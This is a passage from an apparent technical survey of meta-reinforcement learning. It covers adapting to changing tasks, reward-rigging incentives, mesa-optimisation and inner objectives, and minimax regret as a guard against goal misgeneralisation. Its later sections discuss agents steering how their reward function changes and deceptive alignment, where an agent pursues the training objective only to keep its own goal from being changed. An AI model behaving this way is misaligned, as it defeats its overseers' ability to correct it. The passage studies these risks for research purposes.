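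b′(m′) = Σₘ T(m′ | m) · b⁺(m)

where T(m′ | m) is the probability that task m′ follows task m.

With c = 0.05, the adjustment becomes b′ = 0.05 + 0.9b⁺, so the belief never rises above 0.95, however often the lever gives a reward. This cap makes the agent quick to revise its belief when the reward changes.

| Belief in task A | Agent that rules out change, after ten payouts | Agent with c = 0.05, after a long run of payouts |
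|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 0.999999 | 0.935 |
| After one failure | 0.999996 | 0.753 |
| After two failures | 0.99998 | 0.439 |
| Straight failures needed to prefer the right lever | 11 | 2 |

After the task changes, the second agent takes about three pulls on average to change levers. Because it reacts this quickly, it can also move to the worse lever when the task hasn't changed. In task A, two failures in a row are enough to cause this, and they have a probability of 4%. The best value of c is therefore the rate at which tasks actually change.

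Both levers are equally informative, so the agent still has no reason to explore. In most other problems, the agent has to keep exploring occasionally because the rewards may change. For example, an arm that looked poor 50 pulls ago may have improved, and the agent can find out only by trying it again.

### Training on lifetimes that contain changes

The designer doesn't have to program the new update. If the training lifetimes contain switches, the outer loop selects for agents that behave as if they applied it, for the same reason that it selects for Bayesian behaviour on fixed tasks. But including changes in training doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right strategy. Kuo and colleagues' plain *RL²* agent learned it on the switching bandit but not on the moving tiger.

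In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt with fixed weights, Run and Ding (2026) suggest checking whether the training data contains cases where evidence that used to be helpful becomes wrong, and whether training rewards the agent for changing its behaviour. They stress that both must happen within a single lifetime. If each lifetime contains only one task, a dataset can cover thousands of tasks and still teach the agent nothing about conflicting evidence.

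Training under changing conditions may also help agents that later face fixed ones. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) varied physical parameters, such as the length of a pole the agent had to balance, within training episodes, then tested the agents with those parameters fixed. On a walking robot carrying an off-centre load, agents that could observe the load's position scored 151.4 when trained with the best schedule of changes and 31.0 when trained without changes. This comparison favours the schedules because it sets the best of many against a single baseline. The schedules also changed the dynamics, not the reward, and the tests did not measure how fast an agent responds to a switch.

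If an agent has no memory, it can only follow a changing reward by continuing to train its weights. In *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues studied such agents in a grid where one of two objects gives a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the two swap every 100,000 steps. An agent with memory could work out which object is now good from a single pickup, but the memoryless agents had to explore and relearn after every swap. For one type of agent, automatically tuning the amount of exploration raised the score only from 1.24 to 1.32. Giving the tuning method recent rewards as an additional input raised it to 1.74. When the environment changed quickly, tuning without such information gave no consistent advantage.

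### Limiting and weighting the memory

The designer can also make the agent forget old observations, either with a *sliding window*, which keeps only the most recent ones, or with a *discount*, which keeps them all but gives each less weight as it ages. In the two-lever example, an agent that counts only its last ten results needs six straight failures to abandon a lever that had always given a reward. An agent that multiplies its running count by 0.9 before adding each new result needs seven.

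An agent with a shorter window reacts faster but makes more errors when nothing changes. With a window of three, two failures are enough, as they are for the agent with c = 0.05. But in a stable task, the agent would choose the worse lever on about 10% of pulls, compared with 2% for a window of ten.

*Change-point detection* is meant to avoid this trade-off by forgetting only when there is evidence of a change. The agent compares recent results with what its current belief predicts, and discards or down-weights older evidence if they no longer match. A Bayesian version keeps probabilities for how long ago the last change happened, so it can use a long history in stable periods and a short one after a switch. Change-point detection works best for abrupt changes. If the reward drifts slowly, there may be no clear point at which to discard evidence, and a discount works better.

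All these methods can throw away evidence that becomes useful again. If the task alternates between A and B, what the agent learned in the first spell of A applies to the next one. Run and Ding therefore define evidence as valid if using it improves the agent's present decisions, whatever its age. They describe three ways for an agent to get this wrong:

- In *stale imitation*, it copies behaviour that earned high reward before the change.
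- In *context inertia*, a long history outweighs the new evidence, so the agent sees the new rewards but changes its behaviour late.
- In *over-forgetting*, it discards old evidence and has to relearn a task that returns.

A longer memory can make the first two problems worse. Searching a large store of past experience doesn't automatically help, because a search for similar situations may return cases from before the reward changed, and a search for high returns may select behaviour that no longer works. Written memories are particularly risky because a lesson such as "the left lever is best" is just as convincing after it becomes false. Language agents such as LaMer would need a way to date or discard their written reflections.

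The network's design can help it learn how fast to forget. Run and Ding cite 2026 theoretical work by Qin and others in which the gates that control what a network retains act as adjustable forgetting rates. But a compressed hidden state may mix old and new evidence so thoroughly that the agent can't discard only the old evidence.

### Predicting the next task

Forgetting helps only after a change. If tasks follow a pattern, an agent can learn it and prepare for the next task. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) did this with their method LILAC in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*. They assume that the task is fixed within each episode and described by a hidden vector z. The next episode's z depends probabilistically on the current one, and the agent has to learn the probabilities.

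After each episode i, an encoder reads the record τⁱ and produces a distribution q(zⁱ | τⁱ) over descriptions of that episode's task. A decoder uses the description to predict states and rewards. A recurrent network reads the descriptions of past episodes and predicts the next one. These parts learn by maximising

Σᵢ { E[ log p(τⁱ | zⁱ) ] − KL( q(zⁱ | τⁱ) ‖ p(zⁱ | zⁱ⁻¹) ) }

which resembles the VariBAD bound, except that the KL term now compares the description of an episode with the forecast made from earlier episodes. The recurrent network therefore learns how tasks follow one another. The policy trains separately, on return plus a bonus for varied actions.

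During an episode, LILAC's policy uses the forecast of the task variable z and never updates it, so rewards that contradict the forecast have no effect until the episode is over. LILAC also keeps training its weights throughout the sequence of tasks, so its adaptation doesn't come only from an inner learner.

Xie and colleagues tested LILAC on four simulated problems: a robot arm reaching for a hidden target that moved after every episode, a running cheetah with changing winds and target speeds, a small walking robot with a changing load, and an open world where the agent collected food under changing disturbances. LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than three standard methods on all four. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which LILAC builds on, settled on an average behaviour that suited no particular task. A version that modelled hidden state but not how tasks change earned returns that rose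 and fell as the tasks cycled.

In another test, the arm's target moved around a circle by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 radians between episodes, and LILAC performed about equally well at every speed. An agent that only forgets quickly would find the larger jumps harder, so this is good evidence that LILAC was predicting the movement. But regular movement is the easiest kind to predict, and each method had only three training runs. LILAC also assumes that tasks never change during an episode, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

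LILAC has to train on a pattern of change for long enough to learn it. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli, 2021) introduces TRIO, a method meant to let an agent follow patterns it did not see in training. TRIO trains the agent to use any reasonable forecast of the task, and does the forecasting only at test time.

In training, TRIO draws a Gaussian prior at random, draws a task from that prior, and gives the prior to the agent. A recurrent network reads the prior and the history, then estimates the task's description ω, which the designer knows during training. Its loss is

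‖μ − ω‖² + (sum of variances) + (λ/n) · KL( q ‖ prior )

where q is the network's belief, μ is its mean, n is the number of steps in the episode and λ sets the strength of the last term. The first two terms reward accurate and confident estimates. The third keeps the belief near the prior and matters less in longer episodes, when the agent has more evidence of its own. The policy receives the belief, as in VariBAD. In a simpler version, it receives one task sampled from the belief.

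At test time the network weights are fixed. After each episode, TRIO adds its latest estimate of ω to the earlier ones and fits a smooth curve through them with a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of its predictions. The curve's prediction for the next episode becomes that episode's prior. TRIO can therefore use a trend that runs over many episodes, without LILAC's assumption that only the latest task matters.

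A minigolf problem shows the strengths and weaknesses of this approach. Each stroke carries a penalty of 1, overshooting the hole carries a penalty of 100, and the friction of the ground changes over time. When friction rose and fell smoothly, TRIO did as well as a version that received the correct prior for each task. In another test, friction increased gradually, then dropped suddenly when groundskeepers repaired the course. TRIO had predicted that friction would keep rising, so it hit the ball too hard and overshot, but it recovered within a few episodes.

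Besides friction, which is part of the dynamics, Poiani and colleagues also tested changing rewards, with a cheetah that had to match a moving target speed and a four-legged robot that had to reach a moving goal. TRIO beat VariBAD and *RL²* on both tasks, though its performance again fell after sudden jumps and then recovered. VariBAD and *RL²* had to infer the task from scratch in every episode, so the results show that carrying information from one episode to the next helps. They do not show that a fitted curve does this better than a recurrent memory trained on changing tasks.

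### Recognising a change within an episode

A forecast made before an episode can't help if the reward changes during the episode. In *TIMRL*, Qi, Li and Huang (2025) consider goals that can change at any time step. Their agent identifies which of a few known classes of task it currently faces. A transformer picks the class from recent experience, and the agent samples a task description for the policy from that class's own Gaussian distribution. During training, the designer labels the classes, and the Gaussians are trained through a decoder that predicts states and rewards.

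In the tests, a simulated cheetah had to change its running direction, its speed or the direction of its flips partway through an episode, and a four-legged robot had to change direction. The transformer's accuracy at recognising the task class rose from about 60% in the first round of training to about 95% after five rounds. PEARL, which uses a single Gaussian, did not learn these tasks. CEMRL, an earlier method designed for changing tasks, did learn them, and TIMRL earned more reward than CEMRL on only some of them. When Qi and colleagues replaced the transformer's choices with random ones, learning slowed or failed, so the policy depends on the recognised class.

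Accuracy dropped to about 80% when an episode could mix three kinds of task: matching a speed, reaching a place and following a direction. One possible reason is that the loss treats class numbers as quantities. Mistaking class 1 for class 3 is penalised four times as heavily as mistaking it for class 2, although the numbering is arbitrary. Picking a single class also gives the policy no information about uncertainty, which matters most just after a change, when there is little evidence about the new task. The reported accuracy is an average over all the data, so it doesn't measure how long the agent takes to recognise a new task. An agent could be right 95% of the time and make nearly all its errors just after a switch.

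### Measuring recovery

Average return has the same weakness. If changes are rare, an agent can score well by performing strongly between them and failing for a while after each one. Run and Ding recommend plotting performance over the lifetime and measuring several parts of the curve. *Recovery time* is the delay before the agent does nearly as well as a policy that knows the current task:

recovery time = the smallest k for which J(k) ≥ α · J*(k)

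Here J(k) is the agent's average return over a short window that begins k steps after the change, J*(k) is the informed policy's average over the same window, and α is a chosen fraction such as 0.9. *Dynamic regret* measures how much the agent loses because of the delay by adding up the difference in value between the informed policy and the agent's policy at every step. In the two-lever example, the agent that rules out change loses 11 on average before it first prefers the right lever, while the agent with c = 0.05 loses about 1.7.

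*Stale-context sensitivity* tests more directly whether old evidence is to blame:

sensitivity = J(current evidence) − J(current evidence + stale evidence)

To measure how old successes affect the agent after the reward changes, the evaluator records successful behaviour under the old reward, changes the reward, and gives the same agent two histories that differ only in whether they include those successes. The recorded behaviour should have scored very well under the old reward, because weak evidence is easy to ignore. The evaluator should also keep the two histories the same length, for instance by adding neutral material to the one without the old successes.

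Another test is to vary the amount of old evidence. If recovery time keeps growing with that amount, the agent is treating the task as fixed. For example, after 20 payouts, the agent that rules out change needs 21 straight failures to switch, while the agent with c = 0.05 still needs two.

To find the cause of slow recovery, the evaluator can compare the ordinary agent with one that receives only recent history and one whose history starts exactly at the change. If the agent whose history starts at the change does well and the ordinary agent doesn't, the policy is good enough, and the ordinary agent has trouble detecting the change or discarding old evidence. The evaluator should also bring the original task back later, because an agent that always relies on the last few rewards can pass every other test here. Run and Ding mention that a small transformer trained by Rentschler and Roberts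 in 2025 with reinforcement learning adapted to changing grid worlds. They regard it as a proof of concept and want larger models tested with misleading memories too.

### When the agent's actions affect the next reward

In all the methods above, the task changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose instead that the probability of the next task depends on the agent's action, so that T(m′ | m) becomes T(m′ | m, a). In the Bellman equation, an action's value includes the value of the state it leads to, and that state now includes the next reward function. If a competent agent can earn 10 under one reward function and 1 under another, a return-maximising agent will give up as much as 9 in reward to bring about the first instead of the second.

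An agent gains from influencing how its reward function changes if its actions affect which function comes next, its expected return is higher under some functions than others, and its objective includes reward earned after the change. It has no incentive to do so if the changes are independent of its actions, as in LILAC and TRIO. It also has no incentive if the change comes only after its lifetime ends, provided that training creates no incentives that extend across lifetimes.

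An agent can have an incentive to prevent task switches even when both tasks offer equal rewards. An agent that knows which two-lever task it is in earns the same in either, but after each unannounced switch it loses some reward until it detects the change. It would therefore earn more by preventing switches. Whether a trained agent learns to do this depends on whether doing so increased its reward in training.

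Steering is harder to separate from honest learning when the agent finds out about its reward by asking someone. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two properties that a good learning process should have. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines the probability of each reward function R, and the agent's history h matters only as evidence about which environment μ it is in:

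P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with, and *riggable* otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Standard meta-RL is uninfluenceable because the task is sampled at random before the agent acts, so exploring can change only the agent's beliefs about the task.

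In the paper's example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and lets one parent decide which. A child with the banker's reward function gets a reward of 10 for being a banker, and a child with the doctor's reward function gets a reward of 1 for being a doctor.

If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, either choice gives a 50% chance of each career. The process is then unriggable, but the child can still influence the result because the parents may disagree. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks the reward function by picking the parent, so the process is riggable. A return-maximising child asks the mother, even if asking her carries a penalty of 1, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1. But with that penalty, asking her is the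 worse action under either reward function alone.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, where it follows one policy although another is certain to do better by every reward function the agent might learn. But unriggable processes have other problems. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can arrange beforehand to be rewarded for the other side's wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains from the swap because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

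They also trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The child could walk to either parent, or go straight to the money or the stethoscope. If it asked neither parent, it gave each reward function a weight of one half. They treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* agent, whose reward function was the one the mother would have named if asked.

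| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Return by its own reckoning | Return by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

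In the middle row, the ordinary agent can predict the answer and gains by not hearing it, because half the value of the money still counts until it asks. In the top row, it makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict, because the money gets its full value only once the agent hears the answer.

The counterfactual agent has no such incentives, since nothing it does can change what the mother would have said. The same construction can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, but the designer has to specify in advance whose answer counts and under what conditions. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this conflicts with letting people modify the learning process while the agent is running, which designers may also want. A process that people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable.

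## What the outer loop does and does not determine about the agent's goal

We assume that the child in the career problem maximises return, but we make no such assumption about a trained network. The outer loop scores the network on return and keeps the weights that score well. This does not by itself determine what goal, if any, the trained network has.

### Outer and inner objectives

The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches through weights. Its objective is called the *base objective*, or outer objective, and in reinforcement learning this is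 normally expected return. Training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, such as one that predicts the results of several plans and carries out the best. Such a network is called a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective is the *mesa-objective*, or inner objective.

A trained network need not have an inner objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, a network may consist entirely of rules of thumb that training has tuned to work well. Behaviour alone can't show whether a network is an optimiser, because that depends on its internal structure.

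A system's behaviour does support a weaker notion, the *behavioural objective*, which is the reward function that a perfect method would infer from that behaviour. Every system has one, but it may be trivial, as with the bottle cap, whose behavioural objective is roughly to behave like a bottle cap.

If a mesa-optimiser finds the best policy for its own objective, Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relation between the two objectives as

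θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

The outer loop evaluates only the policy π_θ that the weights θ produce, so two inner objectives that lead to the same policy on the training tasks get the same score. For example, if an agent whose training targets were all red blocks later encounters blue targets and red blocks that earn no reward, it may navigate skilfully to the red blocks, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

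Training can fail to separate two objectives even when the data distinguish them. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp rather than the button. But an agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamplight both press as often as they can. The outer loop scores what the agents do, so it can't select between them.

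### Four candidates on two levers

An agent that infers its task could be aiming at several different things. To tell them apart, add a light to the two-lever machine that flashes at every payout. The reward channel gives 1 for a payout and 0 otherwise. Four agents could then play the machine:

- The *channel-seeker* tries to get high numbers on its reward channel.
- The *task-server* tries to do what the current task's reward function favours, and uses the numbers only as evidence about that function.
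- The *proxy-seeker* tries to make the light flash.
- The *rule-follower* keeps a tally of results favouring task A minus results favouring task B. It pulls left if the tally is above zero, right if it is below zero, and either lever if it is zero. It represents no goal.

Suppose the left lever fails on the first pull, which lowers the belief in task A from 0.5 to 0.2. All four agents then pull the right lever, but for different reasons. The channel-seeker expects 0.32 from the left lever and 0.68 from the right. The task-server pulls right because task B, which favours the right lever, has a probability of 0.8. The proxy-seeker does so because the chance of a flash is 0.32 on the left and 0.68 on the right, and the rule-follower because its tally is −1.

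The agreement holds after every history. The belief in task A is above 0.5 exactly when the tally is above zero, which is also exactly when the left lever offers the higher number, is more likely to produce a flash and is more likely to serve the task. If all four agents break ties the same way, they make identical choices and earn about 7.21 over ten pulls. A policy gradient computed from those choices and rewards gives no reason to favour one goal over another.

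Changes to the machine would separate them:

| Change after training | Channel-seeker | Task-server | Proxy-seeker | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light flashes on failures instead of payouts | Favours the better lever | Favours the better lever | Favours the worse lever | Favours the better lever |
| A new button puts 1 on the reward channel at every press, with no payout or flash | Presses the button | Keeps to the levers | Keeps to the levers | Keeps to the levers |
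| The designer tells the agent that task A now has a probability of 99% | Pulls left until failures outnumber payouts by four | Does the same | Does the same | Follows its tally as before |

In the first row, a proxy-seeker that watches only the light gets 7.21 flashes on average. Every flash is now a failure, so it collects 2.79 payouts.

The table assumes that each agent understands the change and can use the new information. A channel-seeker that doesn't know what the button does has no reason to press it, so ignoring the button is weak evidence that an agent doesn't care about its reward channel. A real network could also combine several of these candidates, or behave like different ones in different situations.

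Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to pursue the outer objective reliably. Its weights can contain the objective, or its inner objective can "point to" information about the outer objective in its model of the world. A simpler network may be enough for pointing, because the agent can collect details from its surroundings on each run instead of storing them. The task-server uses pointing, since its weights can't specify which task it faces and its objective has to refer to something it learns during the lifetime.

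An agent that models the outer objective might pursue it only as a means to something else, such as preventing training from changing a different inner objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. The agent must be able to reason about its own training, which is far more than the two-lever task requires.

### What can break the tie

When several goals earn the same return, the training method still influences which one emerges, because it finds some networks more easily than others. One of several hypotheses from Hubinger and colleagues about this is that proxies save computation. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this reasoning unnecessary. A network that seeks a reliable proxy can likewise pursue it without working out each time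 how it leads to reward.

The agent's goal may also depend on the order in which its abilities develop. Gradient descent keeps a new component if the component helps the network in its current state. To pursue a proxy, the network needs only a model of how its actions affect the proxy, but to pursue the outer objective through that proxy, it also needs a model of how the proxy affects reward. The network may therefore become good at pursuing a proxy before it begins to pursue the outer objective, if it ever does.

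Whether an inner search develops at all may depend on how varied the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It costs f(x) of them to build an agent that can do x bits of searching for itself in each task. Training spreads the rest over N tasks that all need different policies, so each task receives

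(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = x². The best value of x is then N/2, as long as training can afford it. With two tasks, x is 1, and each task gets 5,000.5 bits instead of the 5,000 it would get without inner search. With 100 tasks, x is 50, and each task gets 125 bits instead of 100. On these numbers, search adds almost nothing when there are two tasks and a quarter when there are 100. Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it fits the intuition that a tally is enough for two levers.

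### From "Bayes-optimal" to "wants expected return"

An agent with the highest possible expected return does not necessarily want return. Ortega and colleagues argue that perfect training leads to Bayes-optimal behaviour, but their argument doesn't establish why the agent behaves this way or what it would do in other circumstances. On tasks from the training distribution, an observer who treats a Bayes-optimal agent as a return-maximiser will still predict its choices correctly, except where two actions are equally good.

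Even within training, return constrains only part of the agent's behaviour. An optimal agent on the two levers that always breaks ties by pulling left can reach only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories over ten pulls, because each pull has two possible results. There are more than a million possible histories of levers and results. In the roughly 99.9% that it can't reach, the agent could do anything without losing reward, although random exploration early in training will shape its behaviour in some of them.

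Likewise, if training never includes an eleventh pull, a third lever or a light that flashes at the wrong time, many different policies are equally optimal.

Optimal behavior also doesn't determine which computation the agent performs. Mikulik and colleagues found a Bayesian belief in a network's memory, but even that doesn't identify a goal, because a belief represents which task is likely, not what the agent is trying to achieve. The channel-seeker, the task-server and the proxy-seeker could all use the same belief, and the rule-follower's tally carries the same information.

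A better argument for expecting a return-seeking agent is that if the training tasks are varied enough, every simple proxy will fail on some of them, and only agents that follow reward itself will keep scoring well. The goal then depends on which tasks training includes and how much it penalises failure on the rare ones. This argument also doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks a high reward signal from one that tries to do the task the signal measures, as long as the signal is accurate.

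### The dispute over emergent learning algorithms

In 2020, alignment researchers argued about what could be learned from agents of this kind. The argument began with an online summary of an interview with Matthew Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind and a co-author of the papers by Wang and colleagues. According to Botvinick, his group had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks, and a second learning algorithm had appeared in the network's activity without anyone designing it. The researchers concluded that three conditions were enough for this to happen: the network has memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the tasks are related.

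The summary treated this as tentative evidence that training strongly tends to produce mesa-optimisers. Part of the evidence was that performance kept improving within a task while the weights were fixed, and that the inner learner's effective learning rate had moved far from the outer one. If a second learner had emerged unplanned, its aims might also be unplanned.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the result followed from basic theory. If the agent can't see which arm is best, any good policy has to depend on past rewards. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies for simple bandits, so we should expect it to find one that depends on past rewards. Shah compared this to a network that plays the video game Pong and chooses its moves based on the ball's position, which nobody would take as evidence of a new agent inside the network.

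Shah accepted that the network learned through changes in its activity, and that "a separate learning algorithm" was a reasonable description, but he denied that this should much change anyone's expectations about mesa-optimisation. If the term means that the weights encode a search, good behaviour on bandits is almost no evidence for it, because a network could have memorised what good behaviour looks like. If it means anything that learns without weight changes, every generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning would qualify, so the bandit result adds nothing.

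Defenders of the summary replied that machine learning specialists had used similar language. Duan and colleagues also described their recurrent agent as a reinforcement learning algorithm in its own right. The defenders found it hard to see how that agent could find its way through new mazes without something that deserved to be called search. They also argued that if the prefrontal cortex works this way, the only known example of a very general learner contains an inner learner. Shah granted that the original researchers' apparent surprise was some evidence against his view that the result was obvious.

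Another objection was that a simple habit, such as usually choosing whichever picture had recently given the most reward, might solve some of the tasks. The reply was that the trained networks approximate Bayesian inference, which is more than repeating the last rewarded choice. The oracle bandit supports both points. An agent that only repeated rewarded choices would never pull the low-reward eleventh arm first, so the agent trained by Wang and colleagues must have learned something better. But an agent can behave optimally there by pulling the eleventh arm, multiplying its reward by ten, and pulling the arm with that number, which requires no search or stored goal.

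Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimisation. His 2019 paper had already cited the recurrent agents of Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues as the closest that research had come to producing mesa-optimisers, but it left open whether any existing system was one.

On the narrow question, Shah had the better argument. The outer loop rewards adaptation within a lifetime, and observing that adaptation doesn't reveal how the agent adapts or what goal it is pursuing. But an expected result can still matter for safety, because an agent that adapts competently can also be competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

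### Inner search and inner control

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thought the argument conflated two kinds of optimisation that he had distinguished earlier in *Selection vs Control*. In *selection*, a system generates several options, evaluates them and keeps the best, as a chess program does with moves. In *control*, a system steers the one situation it is in. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room gets cold, without comparing possible futures. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not control.

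When applied to trained networks, the distinction separates inner searchers from inner controllers. The bandit results are compatible with inner control but, as another participant had already pointed out, are not evidence of inner search. The rule-follower on two levers is a controller. Controllers don't compare strategies using a model of the world, but Demski doubted that this makes them much less worrying. Unlike a thermostat, which has one fixed response, a controller that contains a learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and may find clever behaviour that its designers didn't foresee.

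Demski also asked why training would build a second learner when it already has one. He suggested that outer rewards may be too rare, so the network benefits from its own inner reward signal, which gives faster feedback. This could lead directly to an inner objective that differs from the outer one. Alternatively, the outer loop may learn too slowly for the task.

Hubinger's more general explanation was that the outer loop can use an action's result only after the agent has acted, so if acting well requires learning during an episode, the agent must do that learning itself. Another participant replied that training could in principle update the weights after every observation, but thought an inner learner would emerge anyway, because a recurrent memory can keep count of recent rewards much more easily than small changes to the weights can. Only Demski's first explanation requires the inner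 learner to have a goal of its own.

Demski also questioned what counts as learning. Suppose a network predicts the weather, and rain always lasts exactly two days. After one rainy day it predicts another, which just reflects a fact about the weather. If streaks vary in length, and longer ones are more likely to continue, its predictions of rain improve with every rainy day. If the patterns also change over time, the network has to keep revising its assumptions and begins to resemble a general learning algorithm, but a new agent doesn't obviously appear at any stage.

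The participants therefore distinguished *task location*, in which an agent works out which familiar task it faces, from *task learning*, in which it acquires a new ability. The two-lever agent only locates its task. Demski thought the difference mattered for safety, since training constrains an agent more tightly if it can only choose among tasks it already knows. He said he had no idea which the reinforcement learning examples showed. Shah thought the two lay on a continuum.

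Others questioned whether search and control can be clearly separated. One argued that a system made only of controllers might approximate search well enough to be just as capable. Another pointed out that an agent can misgeneralise without any search. If a simulated lunar lander always trains with a red landing pad, it may learn to fire its thrusters according to where the red ground is. It would then land skilfully on red ground that isn't the pad.

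Demski initially claimed that the bandit results were significant evidence for mesa-optimisation, but later called the evidence small. Thinking through the issue still made him expect misaligned inner objectives to be much more common. It is reasonable to hold both views, because the lunar lander's failure doesn't depend on what kind of computation the agent runs. A designer can therefore ask which objectives allow such failures without first deciding whether the agent performs search.

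### When training permits the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, answer this question for two objectives. They use "level" for one setting of the environment, which corresponds roughly to a task. The *true goal* is the reward function the designer intends, and the *proxy goal* is another reward function. Write V(π, m) for the expected return of policy π on level m under the true goal. The regret on that level is the shortfall from the best possible policy:

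G(π, m) = max V(π′, m) − V(π, m)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short by more than C under the true goal. In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment the share is β, which is larger than α.

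Training rarely finds the exact optimum. The agent that Duan and colleagues trained on 50-armed bandits, for instance, earned about 5% less than the Gittins method. The theorems therefore allow the outer loop to return any policy whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best score.

Theorem 1 is about maximising expected return on a fixed training distribution. Returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy within the training tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.

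The proof constructs such a policy. On non-distinguishing levels, the policy pursues the proxy and loses nothing. On distinguishing levels, it pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than C but can't lose more than 1, since that is the whole range of returns. Its average losses are therefore

training loss ≤ α × 1 ≤ ε
deployment loss > β × C

Theorem 2 replaces average return with *minimax expected regret*. An adversary sees the policy and chooses the mix of levels that maximizes the policy's regret, and the policy is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also has a true return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels.

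If the agent can see which level it is on, a single policy can act optimally on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε whichever levels an adversary chooses, and therefore also on any deployment mix of the same levels.

### A worked case

For example, an agent might have to walk through a maze to a block marked as the target. It gets a reward of 1 if the first block it touches is the target and 0 otherwise, and discounting is negligible. In 99% of training mazes, the only block is the target, which is red. In the other 1%, the target is blue and there is a red decoy. The proxy goal is to touch a red block, so α = 0.01. Suppose ε = 0.02.

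A perfect agent earns 1 on average in training. An agent that always goes to the red block earns 0.99, which is well within the tolerance. Suppose 90% of deployment mazes have a blue target and a red decoy. The red-seeking agent then earns 0.1 on average, a loss of 0.9. It loses a full point in each of these mazes, so C can be any number below 1. With C = 0.95, Theorem 1 guarantees a loss of more than 0.855.

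If the outer loop minimises worst-case regret instead, the adversary can choose a maze with a decoy every time. The red-seeking agent's regret in these mazes is 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02, so training can't return that agent. A policy within the tolerance can go to the decoy at most 2% of the time in any of these mazes.

Theorem 1 gives no result when α is above ε, but that doesn't mean maximising expected return is suddenly safe. With α = 0.05, an agent that went to the decoy in 40% of decoy mazes would lose 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 in training, which is still acceptable. In general, the tolerance allows the agent to be wrong in a share ε/α of these mazes. If its mistakes occur at random, the losses look like this:

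| Share of decoy mazes in training (α) | How often the agent can choose the decoy | Loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 4% | 0.036 |
| Any share, minimising worst-case regret | 2% | 0.018 |

A designer who knew that colour was the problem could therefore get most of the benefit by putting decoys in half the training mazes. The advantage of minimax regret is that nobody needs to identify the proxy beforehand.

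### What the theorems assume

Theorem 1 establishes only that a bad policy is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't model which of the acceptable policies a network is likely to learn. The arguments about simplicity and saved computation address that question. An outer loop whose bias happens to be favorable might avoid the proxy even without decoys.

Theorem 2 applies only if the set of levels includes the distinguishing ones. If the designer's simulator can't produce a blue target, no adversary can choose a level that has one. The theorem also assumes that the adversary finds the exact worst mix of levels, although the guarantee weakens only gradually if the adversary finds a mix that is close to the worst. The guarantee limits only how much return the agent loses, so an agent may still pursue a proxy when doing so reduces return by no more than ε.

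Maximising worst-case *return* would not give the same protection as minimising worst-case regret. If one maze has no path to the target, every policy earns 0 there, so a perfect agent and a red-seeking one both have a worst-case return of 0. Regret on that maze is also 0 for both, because no policy could have done better, so the adversary has to look for a maze where the agent's choice affects the return.

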